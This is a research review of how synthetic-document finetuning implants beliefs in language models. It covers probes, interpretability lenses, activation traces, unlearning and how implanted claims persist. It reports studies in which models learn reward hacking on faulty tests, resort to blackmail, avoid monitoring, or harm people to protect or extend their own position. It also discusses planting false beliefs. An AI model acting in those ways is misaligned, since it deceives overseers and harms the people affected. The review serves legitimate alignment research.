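Slocum and colleagues describe the claims that passed as linearly indistinguishable from genuine knowledge, but their experiment shows only that the direction learned from the other 59 subjects did not separate true from false statements about the subject being tested. A direction fitted to that subject alone would almost always separate them, because Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 activations per token at each layer and there are only a few dozen statements about the subject.

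### What the probe was reading

The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find out what the stricter probe relied on. This is a second network that expresses a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Many of these directions respond to a theme that people can recognise. The researchers fitted a probe to all 60 subjects, compared its direction with every direction in the set, and read texts that activated the 20 closest matches. A positive score in the table means the theme pushed the probe towards "true".

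| Theme | Score |
|---|---|
| False claims about geography and history | −0.36 |
| Conspiracy theories and other unsupported claims | −0.29 |
| Impossible "what if" scenarios, such as a snail crawling round the moon | −0.26 |
| Cautious or traditional choices | +0.31 |
| Classification labels, especially "true" and "false" | +0.33 |
| Being normal or statistically typical | +0.34 |

The themes with negative scores are the ones we would expect if the model partly disbelieved the claims. One claim, that Western intelligence fabricated the Berlin Wall, reads like a conspiracy theory regardless of training. The link with hypothetical scenarios is more interesting because it suggests that the model may represent some implanted claims as suppositions.

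The "normal" theme probably comes from the wording of the SDF documents, which use words for surprise and shock much more often than ordinary web text because they present the claim as an unexpected discovery. The probe may have learned to classify surprising claims as false. That wouldn't show that the model represents them as false, since people often believe things that surprise them. An experimenter could test this explanation by making the documents for implanted truths express just as much surprise, then checking whether the probe still detects the implanted falsehoods.

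This analysis used a probe fitted slightly differently from those in the main test, so it can't explain why any particular claim passed or failed. It does show that the direction the researchers called truth was a mixture.

### Looking for words of doubt

Sutradhar and Roger used the Jacobian lens to look for signs that a model represents a claim as false. The lens, which Wes Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, translates activations from the middle of a model into words.

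A model's last step turns the activations of its final layer into probabilities for the next token, but the activations of earlier layers are not yet in a form suited to that step. For each layer l, the lens uses a matrix J_l that approximates how the final activations respond to small changes in that layer's activations, h_l. Applying the model's last step to J_l h_l gives a ranking of tokens. The top tokens are those that the layer's activations push the output towards, even if the model never writes them.

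The researchers fitted the lens to Qwen3-8B using 24 short, general texts. At each token, they counted how many of the ten highest-ranked words were on a list of words about falsity, such as "wrong", "mistaken" and "untrue". The list included 35 Chinese terms as well as 15 English ones because Qwen's activations often point to Chinese words. The counts below are averaged over layers 16 to 28 and come from the point where the model has just finished reading a claim in its prompt.

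| Model | Claim in the prompt | Falsity words among the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| SDF on one false claim | The same claim | 0.006 |
| SDF on one false claim | False claims on which it was not trained | 0.324 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | True | 0.010 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | False | 0.013 |

The results for ordinary SDF are the most informative. A model trained on one false claim produced no more falsity words for that claim than the original model did for true claims. It still produced many for other false claims, so training had not removed the signs of doubt altogether. But it produced about 40 per cent fewer for those other claims than the original model did, which may be another symptom of reality drift.

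The researchers found a similar pattern when they averaged the count over the tokens of an answer. If the original model wrote its own answer, it would usually reject a false claim using words like "incorrect", which would automatically raise its count. So they measured its activations as it processed an answer written by the prompt-conditioned model, which accepted the claim. The count was still well above its level when the prompt contained no claim.

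These results, in which the lens found clear signs of doubt, conflict with those of the general-knowledge probe, which classed most prompted claims as true. The experiments differ in too many ways to tell which result is right. Slocum and colleagues used a much larger model and long, persuasive prompts, while Sutradhar and Roger put a bare sentence in a tag.

Prompt-conditioned SDF trains a model to accept whatever claim is in the tag, and its low count has a less favourable explanation. Training reduced the signs of doubt about falsehoods in the system prompt generally, and the tag removed almost all that remained. When the researchers put simple false statements in the system prompt, the original model's count was 1.46 with the tag and 1.74 without it. The trained models' counts were practically zero with the tag and between 0.31 and 0.34 without it.

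This could mean that the model accepts whatever is in the tag, or that training suppressed the signs of doubt without producing acceptance. The lens measures how strongly a middle layer pushes the output towards words of doubt, and training a model to write without doubt may weaken that push directly. The concern is greater for the model rewarded for asserting claims without mentioning its prompt.

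To check whether the lens had merely stopped working on the changed models, Sutradhar and Roger fitted a new lens to each trained model. The results stayed the same. They also compared the falsity count for each of 80 claims with how often the model kept the claim through two rebuttals. In the prompt-conditioned model the two were unrelated, with a correlation of 0.03. In the rewarded model the correlation was −0.37, so the model was somewhat more likely to abandon claims that produced more words of doubt.

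A low count of words expressing doubt is weak evidence that the model represents a claim as true, because a model that represents the claim as neither true nor false would also produce few of them. For example, the original model is unlikely to produce the word "false" when it processes a sentence about an unknown bridge. For such claims, the experimenter should test whether training changed a measure of acceptance, since there may have been no doubt to remove.

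### Traces on unrelated text

Fine-tuning can also change a model's activations when it reads text that has nothing to do with the new claim. The experiments in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* measured this by running a model before and after fine-tuning on the same 10,000 samples of web text. At the middle layer, the experimenters subtracted the earlier activations from the later ones and averaged the differences for each of the first five tokens:

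δ = average of (h_after − h_before).

Fine-tuning a model on false baking advice seems to have affected more than its treatment of cakes, because δ was related to baking even on text about other things. When the experimenters translated δ into tokens, they obtained words such as "culinary". When they added a multiple of δ to the activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model began to write instructions for baking a cake.

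One study gave activation differences from 33 fine-tuned models, 20 of them made by SDF, to an agent based on GPT-5 that had to work out what each model had been trained for. When the agent could ask each model five questions, it identified at least the broad purpose of the training in 91 per cent of cases. Agents that didn't see the activation differences did so in 39 per cent of cases, even with 50 questions.

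Such a trace is good evidence that training took place, which could be useful to a developer who didn't know a model's history, but it is poor evidence that the model believes what the documents stated. The same agent earned a high grade, which for SDF required specific details of the false claims, in only 30 per cent of cases. The trace revealed the subject of the training far more reliably than it revealed the claims. Activations that drift towards "cake" do not indicate a baking temperature, and documents that denied the false advice would probably produce the same drift.

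One of the 33 models complicates this. It was trained only on number sequences, chosen to give it a preference for cats, and its trace pointed to cats even though the sequences never mentioned them. So a trace can reflect a preference the model acquired in training as well as the subject of its training text, though having a preference for cats doesn't mean the model believes any claim about them.

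A model can also lose most of the trace while keeping much of what it learned about the claim. The experimenters suspected that traces were a form of overfitting, since a model can predict documents about cake slightly better if it is always biased towards cake, so they mixed ordinary web text into the training data. Adding one web sample for every ten synthetic documents weakened the traces considerably, and with equal amounts the agents could no longer reliably identify the training. The mixing also weakened acceptance of the false claims in Llama 3.2 1B, but acceptance fell much less in the Qwen and Gemma models.

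This also matters for the stricter probe. To save computing, Slocum and colleagues left out their usual web text when training on 40 claims at once. The omission may have made the traces of training stronger than usual, which is another reason to use implanted truths as controls.

### Four requirements

Herrmann and Levinstein set four requirements for calling an internal representation a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

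Accuracy requires the representation to match the facts on subjects where the model should be right. Donald Davidson argued similarly that, when interpreting a stranger's language, we can't make sense of what someone believes unless we assume that most of it is true. But the requirement can't apply to the implanted falsehoods, because a good measure of belief would label a falsehood "true" if the model believed it. Because a developer who controls a model's training text can mislead it, Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of accurate ones. They rejected this as too hard to test, but allowed that it may suit models trained on specially written text. For an SDF model, it makes sense to check accuracy on subjects other than the implanted falsehoods. Both probes that Slocum and colleagues trained seem to pass that check.

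Coherence means that a probe's readings should be logically consistent and stay the same when a claim is reworded. If a probe classes "Mira Osk designed the Varnholt Bridge" as true, it should class the denial as false and the paraphrase "The Varnholt Bridge is the work of Mira Osk" as true. The experimenter can test this without knowing the facts, which makes coherence especially useful for invented claims.

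Probes have failed tests of coherence badly. Levinstein and Herrmann examined a probe by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell that classified common facts with over 80 per cent accuracy. When the test included negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent. Slocum and colleagues later tested a small part of coherence by requiring opposite readings for the true and false versions of a claim. Testing negations and compound sentences would cover more of it.

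Uniformity requires the same method of reading to work across subjects. If truth lay in one direction for cities and the opposite direction for numbers, a single probe would not count as having found it. Researchers can check this by training a probe on 59 subjects and testing it on another. A probe fitted to DBpedia categories that also works on gravity and golf partly meets the requirement. The weaker results on chats show that uniformity is harder to achieve across formats. Fine-tuning can also disturb the representation. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, a probe fitted to Qwen3-14B before SDF was worse at telling real things from fictional ones afterward, so experimenters should check a probe again on the fine-tuned model.

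The remaining requirement is use, which means that the representation should guide what the model writes. A probe alone can't establish this, because the information it detects may have no effect on the output.

### Being distinguishable and being disbelieved

When the stricter probe detects an implanted claim, the model may still believe that claim. The researchers trained the probe on the actual facts, labelling every implanted falsehood false whatever the model believed. Its success shows that something in the activations separates the falsehoods from the truths, but the difference could be doubt, surprise, or a record of where the claim came from. For example, a woman who reads in a newspaper that her street is built over a plague pit may remember her surprise for years without ever doubting the report.

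Slocum and colleagues also suggest that a capable model that knew about SDF might use such marks to work out which of its claims were implanted. The marks would then give it a reason to disbelieve those claims, even if they had not indicated disbelief before.

It is just as risky to conclude that a model believes a claim because a probe can't distinguish the claim from true ones. The stricter probe used a single direction in one layer. A model could represent doubt in another layer, or in a combination of activations that no single direction captures. It could also represent no doubt until something prompts it to check the claim, as happened when the gravity model criticised a text.

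All of the after-cutoff events passed the stricter probe, but Llama already treated many of them as plausible before fine-tuning. Passing is therefore weak evidence that the documents had an effect, unless the probe gave a different result then.

Twin models would remove several of these doubts. The documents for Osk and for Ilse Tarn are equally synthetic and equally surprising, so neither property can explain the reversal if the probe scores Osk higher in one twin and Tarn higher in the other. Familiarity could still explain it, because each twin has seen one of the names far more often. Adding denials separates familiarity from truth. The table gives the expected readings for the twin trained on Osk.

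| Statement | If the probe reads truth | If the probe reads familiar pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Mira Osk designed the Varnholt Bridge | True | True |
| Ilse Tarn designed the Varnholt Bridge | False | False |
| Mira Osk did not design the Varnholt Bridge | False | True |
| Ilse Tarn did not design the Varnholt Bridge | True | False |

### Changing the representation

To test whether the model uses the supposed mark of truth, an experimenter has to change the mark and see whether the model behaves differently. In the example with two activations, the sentence about Osk had h = (2, 0.5) after fine-tuning, which gave z = 2.5. Subtracting w = (2, −1) leaves h = (0, 1.5) and z = −2.5, so the probe's estimate falls from 0.92 to 0.08. The experimenter makes this change while the model processes the sentence, lets the remaining layers finish, and reads the model's output.

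Suppose the model plans an exhibition about the bridge after its representation of the claim about Osk has been moved towards "false" along the direction the probe found. If the model leaves Osk out, or treats her role as a rumour, the direction works partly like a belief. If it denies her role when asked directly but still builds the exhibition around her, the direction affects only what the model asserts. If nothing changes, the probe found information that the model carries but doesn't use. Moving a sentence about an unfamiliar designer towards "true" should also make the model start to rely on that sentence.

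Slocum and colleagues only read activations in their probe experiments. The experiments on activation differences did include an intervention, though on the trace instead of on truth. At each token, the experimenters replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along δ with the corresponding part from the original model:

h_new = P h_before + (I − P) h_after, with P = δδᵀ / ‖δ‖².

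P extracts the component along δ, and I − P keeps the rest unchanged. In all three models tested, the change made the synthetic documents harder to predict, so the models had been using the trace. In two of the three, it made ordinary web text easier to predict, which supports the view that the trace reflected overfitting.

The experimenters' choice of baseline would matter just as much when testing a truth direction. Changing activations along a random direction usually does almost nothing, because the model makes little use of most directions, so almost any direction it does use looks important beside it. They instead used the difference between two activations from ordinary chats. Swapping along these directions had almost no effect in two of the models but a larger effect in Gemma, which fine-tuning had changed more throughout.

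Self-patching, described earlier, showed that moving activations can make a stored fact usable, but it did not test whether the model represents the fact as true. To test that, the experimenter would need to change the truth reading for the Osk claim without changing the readings for other sentences. Changing a general truth direction would presumably also affect "Paris is the capital of France". A model that treated every claim as false would leave Osk out of the exhibition too, so the omission alone would not show that the reading for the Osk claim was responsible.

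## Lasting through later training

The tests so far examine a model soon after it has learned a claim. Developers often go on training it, to improve its manners in conversation, its coding or its knowledge of recent events, and each new batch of text shifts the weights that hold the claim. Suppose a model learns from synthetic documents that Mira Osk designed the Varnholt Bridge, and its developers then train it for a month on other material. Someone who asks whether the claim lasted could mean any of three things:

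- whether the model still answers "Osk";
- whether the weights still store the claim, even if the model no longer gives the answer;
- whether having learned the claim changes what the model learns next. If later documents say that the bridge's designer was left-handed, for example, the model might conclude that Osk was.

A model can still store the name "Osk" after it stops giving it as an answer. Even a model that answers perfectly can respond to new training like one that was never trained on the claim.

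### Forgetting curves

In 1885 the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised nonsense syllables and tested himself after increasing delays. *Forgetting in order to Remember Better* (2018) recounts that he forgot fastest just after learning and then more slowly, a pattern known as the forgetting curve. For a language model, the curve has to be plotted against the amount of later training instead of days, because the model's weights change only during training. *Retentive or Forgetful?* (2023) plots such curves by training a model on one group of facts after another and tracking its score on a single type of fact throughout.

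Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, tracked individual invented facts through further fine-tuning. They wrote five short, absurd texts, one of which claimed that mammals come from Uranus and reached Earth 79 million years ago. Each text had a few odd keywords, such as "Uranus" and "toilet". A mundane version used the same keywords in sensible places, and a jumbled version put the words in random order. They added rewordings of one text at a time to the fine-tuning data for Google's PaLM-8B, then continued fine-tuning without that text and checked whether the model still predicted the keywords.

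The model remembered the absurd facts much longer than their mundane or jumbled versions. After training on 200 rewordings of an absurd fact, it still predicted keywords 10,000 training steps later. After only ten presentations, it forgot quickly at first, but the forgetting then levelled off and it retained some keywords. Surprise alone can't explain the difference, since jumbled text is surprising too.

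This may not contradict the finding that egregious claims are the hardest to implant. Predicting "Uranus" in a familiar passage only requires reproducing the text, which a model could do even if it would classify the passage as nonsense when asked. Five texts are also a small sample.

Sun and colleagues then looked for what would erase such a fact. The memory depended on a small share of the weight changes that the absurd text had caused. It survived when the researchers discarded the smallest 90 per cent of those changes, but not when they discarded the largest 20 per cent. The changes were almost unrelated in direction to those from ordinary fine-tuning, with a cosine similarity of 0.003 on a scale where 1 means the same direction. That may be why ordinary fine-tuning did so little to overwrite them.

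Their remedy was to pause training every 500 steps, keep the largest 15 per cent of the weight changes made since the last pause, and undo the rest. Keyword accuracy fell to nearly zero, while the model learned its main task about as well as before. The planted text was rare in this experiment, so the largest changes presumably came from the main task. Because the procedure runs while the planted text is still appearing in the training data, it works more by preventing a memory from building up than by erasing an old one. Keyword accuracy measures only what the model still produces, so it can't show that nothing remained in the weights.

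### Claims inserted before post-training

Developers can also insert documents in mid-training, a stage between pre-training and post-training, but the model then has to retain the inserted claims through all later training. Recent experiments suggest that models retain plain claims better than the behavior those claims were meant to encourage.

*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* trained a Qwen model on documents about an invented company, Nexus Research, and its AI model, then post-trained it on 200,000 examples. Afterwards, the Qwen model still put the probability that the company and its AI model were real at about 95 per cent, against 53 per cent for a control model never trained on the documents. The documents were also meant to instil an undue concern for animal welfare. On a 100-point scale for how clearly a model showed this concern, the Qwen model scored 46, the control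 29, and a model trained on the documents after post-training 66. Post-training may have weakened the concern, or training on the documents later may simply have had a stronger effect.

Cho and colleagues mid-trained versions of a larger model, Nemotron Super, which has 120 billion weights, with and without documents about good conduct. The figures below show how often the model resorted to blackmail, after each stage of training, in a test that gave it the opportunity. The first row comes from Cho and colleagues, and the others from *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*.

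| Stage | With the documents | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 0% | 19% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 31.5% | 37% |
| After reinforcement learning | 32.5% | 45% |

With 400 samples per model, the 5.5-point gap after supervised fine-tuning has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so it could easily be chance. The 12.5-point gap after reinforcement learning is too large for that. The documents therefore still had some effect at the end, but they no longer came close to preventing the behaviour.

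When Google DeepMind's interpretability team used mid-training to give Gemini 3 Flash a set of desirable traits, early versions could list the traits when asked about important values but didn't reliably show them in conversation. After the team improved the documents, mid-training helped on most of its safety tests, often adding to the gains from chat training. Jose and Stastny report that Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2026 that the gains from mid-training on alignment documents disappeared in more realistic tests, or after later training in reasoning.

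### Savings

When a model stops giving an answer, it may have lost the claim or only the means of producing it. Ebbinghaus found a way to tell these apart in people. Material that he seemed to have forgotten took him less time to learn again, and psychologists call the difference savings:

savings = (effort to learn − effort to relearn) / effort to learn.

If a list took 20 minutes to learn the first time and 14 minutes a year later, the savings are 30 per cent, even if the learner could recall no items before starting again.

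Korean-born adults who were adopted as small children in Sweden or the Netherlands, and who remember no Korean, learn to distinguish its sounds faster than other people there do. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, reproduced this effect with speech recognition models, which they trained on one language and then abruptly switched to another. After 4,000 updates on French, a model first trained on German had an accuracy of 25.9 per cent on German, about what it scored when the researchers replaced the speech with shuffled input. Yet the switched models relearned their first language 14 per cent faster than models that had never been trained on it learned it.

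Faster relearning doesn't show what knowledge survived. The traces were mainly in the lowest layers, which process sound at a level below a language's distinct consonants and vowels, so faster relearning is no evidence that the German model had kept any German words. Models that had started with English, a related language, also showed part of the advantage in recognising German sounds. Plantinga and colleagues therefore needed these models as a control, and the original German models relearned German faster than the controls learned it.

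### Savings for a single fact

In *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, Zhou (2026) applied the same logic to single facts. One such fact was that the element of an invented place, Myrorak, is zoridium. For each fact, he gave copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B one of three histories.

- The taught copy read that Myrorak's element is zoridium.
- The control copy read about Myrorak and about zoridium equally often, but never together.
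- The misled copy read that Myrorak's element is queltrium.

Zhou then trained all copies on the same stream of about 3,000 other facts, with no reminders of what had been taught. After 100 steps, when the taught copy's lead over the control was near its lowest, he taught each copy the correct fact and tracked how fast its log-odds rose. The log-odds of an answer are log(p / (1 − p)), where p is its probability among the eight elements offered as choices. He subtracted each copy's starting log-odds so that a higher starting point would not count as learning.

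The taught copy improved faster than the control in all three training runs. By a rougher measure, relearning a fact took about 0.7 fewer updates than the nearly four needed to learn a new one, a saving of 18 per cent. The misled copy had practised answering the same question but had no advantage over the control, so familiarity with the question alone doesn't seem to explain the savings.

However, the forgetting was only partial. The taught copy's odds on the right answer were still about one and a half times the control's. The advantage remained after Zhou adjusted for this difference statistically, but the adjustment relies partly on extrapolation. When he tried to force deeper forgetting, the copies became indistinguishable only because the training had ruined both. All of these results come from one small model.

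The taught copy's lead also shrank and then partly recovered during the stream, although the fact never reappeared. Testing at only one point can therefore mislead an experimenter. The savings, by contrast, stayed almost level between steps 50 and 250, so the forgetting seen in the model's answers was a poor guide to how much the earlier learning still helped.

### Facts that return without being taught again

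Relearning has a drawback as a test because the experimenter supplies the answer. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this by retraining a model on some forgotten facts and testing it on others.

They were studying unlearning, which developers use to remove dangerous or private information. They first defined full removal. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the weights of a model that learned it, and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The information is gone if

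I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Twin models illustrate the idea. If unlearning has completely removed the designer's name, nobody can tell from the weights which twin learned "Osk" and which learned "Tarn".

Nobody can compute this quantity for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it by experiment. They applied unlearning to a set of facts in Llama 3 8B, retrained the model on four-fifths of them, and tested it on the remaining fifth. The facts had to be independent, like the years of unrelated events, so that learning some would not help the model guess the others. Any of the held-out facts that the model recalled must therefore have remained in its weights after unlearning.

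For facts from pre-training, the model recovered at least 88 per cent of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining, with all three unlearning methods tested. Later work supports this result. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) tested six methods and concluded that existing ones tend either to leave the knowledge recoverable or to damage the model badly. Zhou reports that Zheng and colleagues, also in 2025, attributed much of the forgetting in ordinary continued training to the model losing its ability to do the task while retaining the knowledge.

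The results were different for facts taught by fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger taught the model random birth years for invented people and then applied unlearning. With two of the three methods, the recovery rate stayed below 35 per cent. Even this figure overstates what the model retained, because the questions had four options and some could be answered correctly by guessing. A model that had never learned the birth years reached up to 31.2 per cent after the same retraining. If the original model answered nearly every question correctly, a recovery rate of 35 per cent is hardly distinguishable from no recovery.

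They suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse. If so, inserted knowledge may be less durable than knowledge from pre-training, at least against deliberate removal. But the evidence comes from one set of bare facts, without the thousands of varied documents that SDF provides.

The test can also miss stored facts. Deeb and Roger checked how well it works on knowledge that is certainly there. They taught a model birth years using only the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and trained the second half to suppress the answers. Accuracy fell from 98 to 35 per cent, and retraining on other birth years raised it to 83. The test might still fail on a model that suppressed each fact in a different place.

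### The copy that never learned

Both tests need a comparison with a model that never learned the claim. Suppose a developer teaches a model the designers of 200 invented bridges, with the names assigned at random. The model names 90 per cent of them correctly at first, but only 4 per cent after a month of unrelated training. She retrains this model on 100 of the bridges and tests it on the other 100. Separately, she starts again from the model that scored 4 per cent and counts how many updates it needs to relearn the designers of those other 100. She runs both tests on two more copies that had the same month of unrelated training, one that never read about the bridges and one that read documents naming different designers.

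| Copy | Score on the 100 bridges set aside | Score after retraining on the other 100 | Updates needed to relearn them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taught these designers | 4% | 41% | 12 |
| Never taught | 3% | 5% | 20 |
| Taught different designers | 3% | 4% | 22 |

Retraining raised the taught copy's score by 37 points. Some of that gain could come from learning what sort of name the developer favours, but this raised the never-taught copy's score by only 2 points. With the never-taught copy's score of 5 as the baseline, the taught copy recovered (41 − 5) / (90 − 5), or 42 per cent, of what it had lost.

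The savings are (20 − 12) / 20, or 40 per cent. Comparing the taught copy with the one that learned different designers would give 45 per cent, which is too high because that copy first has to unlearn the wrong names. Zhou makes the same point about his misled copies. If the copy taught different designers had also needed only 12 updates, the savings would be due to familiarity with the bridges and would not be evidence that the model retained anything about Osk.

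Even when the two copies score equally, one may have a head start. The taught copy might give "Osk" a probability of 10 per cent and the never-taught copy 0.01 per cent, while both usually answer with another name. The developer should therefore compare probabilities before she compares speeds.

Savings show that training left a memory trace, but a model that needs 12 more updates before it can use the claim has not retained it by this report's definition. The evidence is stronger if the model answers "Osk" again after retraining on other bridges. The retraining never mentioned Osk, so the answer must come from the state that the original documents produced, whereas Kent could describe his accident only because Gray had told him about it again.

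### A belief that did not steer later training

Jose and Stastny's *Shallow Beliefs* tests whether inserted knowledge influences later learning, the remaining sense of lasting. It starts from the finding that a model trained by reinforcement learning on badly designed tasks may learn to exploit their flaws (reward hacking) and then misbehave in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. One remedy, inoculation prompting, involves telling the model during training that exploiting the flaws is acceptable in this case. The model still learns to exploit them, but the misbehaviour spreads much less.

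A prompt helps only if the developer controls the later training. Jose and Stastny asked whether a belief inserted before that training could have the same effect. Their 56,000 documents, about 200 million tokens in total, described a world in which reward hacking helps developers find and repair flawed tasks. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents and an equal number of ordinary ones.

The model then expressed the new view more than the original model did on direct, generality and robustness tests adapted from Slocum and colleagues. It also judged examples of reward hacking more favourably, whether they were presented as its own work or another model's. Scoring was stricter than in the earlier experiments because ambiguous answers counted against the belief.

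The models then went through reinforcement learning on coding problems with faulty tests, which a correct solution would fail but an exploit could pass. By the end of this training, the models that learned to exploit the tests did so almost every time. Jose and Stastny measured wider misbehaviour by averaging ten scores, eight from conversations with an automated auditor and two from scenarios in which the model could harm people to protect or extend its own position.

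The four runs that began with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Nine scores can be divided into groups of four and five in 126 ways, and the actual division separates the groups the most. That gives p = 1/126, or 0.008, the smallest value possible with so few runs. The difference is therefore unlikely to be chance, though all the runs used the same model and set of tasks.

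Part of the difference existed before reinforcement learning. The documents alone had raised one of the ten scores from about 0 to about 0.9. That score was for a scenario about avoiding monitoring, which is not in the table.

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | After learning to reward hack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the documents | 0.265 | 0.298 | 0.033 |
| With the documents | 0.298 | 0.432 | 0.134 |

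The increase was four times as large with the documents. The model with documents reached only 0.334 when the researchers repaired the faulty tests before training it, so most of the increase depended on learning to reward hack. That model also learned to reward hack sooner, but Jose and Stastny argue that this didn't give it more training in reward hacking, because training stops changing the weights once every answer earns the same reward.

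In a second experiment, documents did affect later learning. The model was trained on about 19,000 documents claiming that models that reward hack tend to judge actions by their consequences. After the same reinforcement learning, it justified its ethical judgements by consequences much more often. Neither the documents nor the reinforcement learning had much effect alone.

### Why the documents failed

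Jose and Stastny conclude that SDF can add an association more easily than it can override one. Pre-training had presumably already linked reward hacking with bad conduct, but it had established no strong link between reward hacking and a theory of ethics. The second set of documents was only a third the size of the first, so the amount of text alone can't explain why the second set worked better. The amount may still matter relative to what it has to overcome, and 200 million tokens are very few compared with the trillions in pre-training.

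This explains why the documents might fail to help, but not why they made matters worse. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened the old link between reward hacking and misalignment. The documents had to mention the usual view of reward hacking to reject it, and one describes reward hacking as "not a symptom of misalignment" but a source of useful information. Mayne and colleagues found that models often learn a claim even when the surrounding text denies it, so sentences like this could have taught the association they were meant to break. Diluting the documents with more ordinary text did not reduce the misbehaviour present before reinforcement learning, which suggests that the documents' content caused that part of it. An experimenter could test the explanation by rewriting the documents to praise reward hacking without mentioning misconduct.

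Another possibility is that values behave differently from facts. Many of the questions could be answered from facts about the invented world, such as whether a standards body had published rules on reward hacking. A model might learn that everyone in that world approves of reward hacking without coming to approve of it itself. The early Gemini models fit this explanation, since they could list traits they didn't show. But in the consequentialism experiment, the documents did change how the model reasoned about ethics, which counts against a simple version of this explanation.

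The evidence doesn't show which of these explanations is right, and more than one may be. I think the strengthened link best explains the extra misbehaviour, since neither of the others predicts any. Repeating the belief tests after reinforcement learning would also help. If the model no longer approved of reward hacking, the inserted belief was lost, but if it still approved, the belief survived without having the effect the researchers hoped for.

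### A fair demand on knowledge?

Jose and Stastny propose that predictable effects on later training would be evidence of a deep change in belief. This is reasonable for factual learning, because what people know affects what they learn from new information. Someone who knows that Osk designed the bridge, and then reads that its designer was left-handed, learns that Osk was left-handed.

Reinforcement learning, by contrast, gives the model no evidence about whether the behaviour it rewards is acceptable. A man who knows that his neighbour's dog is harmless may still become afraid of dogs after another one bites him, and his fear doesn't show that he never knew. Similarly, a model could hold a belief about reward hacking that doesn't affect how rewards change its behaviour.

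An effect on later learning also does not prove that a model holds any claim. The speech models that began with German reached 80 per cent accuracy in French with 30 per cent fewer updates than models that began with French. Training on German had evidently prepared them to learn French, though it had taught them no facts about the language.

A fairer test would use twin models. The experimenter trains both twins on new documents which say, without naming anyone, that the designer of the Varnholt Bridge was left-handed, and then asks each twin about Osk and Tarn. If each twin calls only the designer from its own inserted claim left-handed, that claim has shaped what it learned from the documents. If neither does, the cause may be that models generally have difficulty combining facts they learned separately. The experimenter should therefore run the same test with a claim from pre-training,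 such as that Gustave Eiffel's company built the Eiffel Tower. If the model also fails to connect a new fact about the tower's builder with Eiffel's company, its failure with Osk isn't evidence that the inserted claim is less firmly established than what it learned in pre-training.
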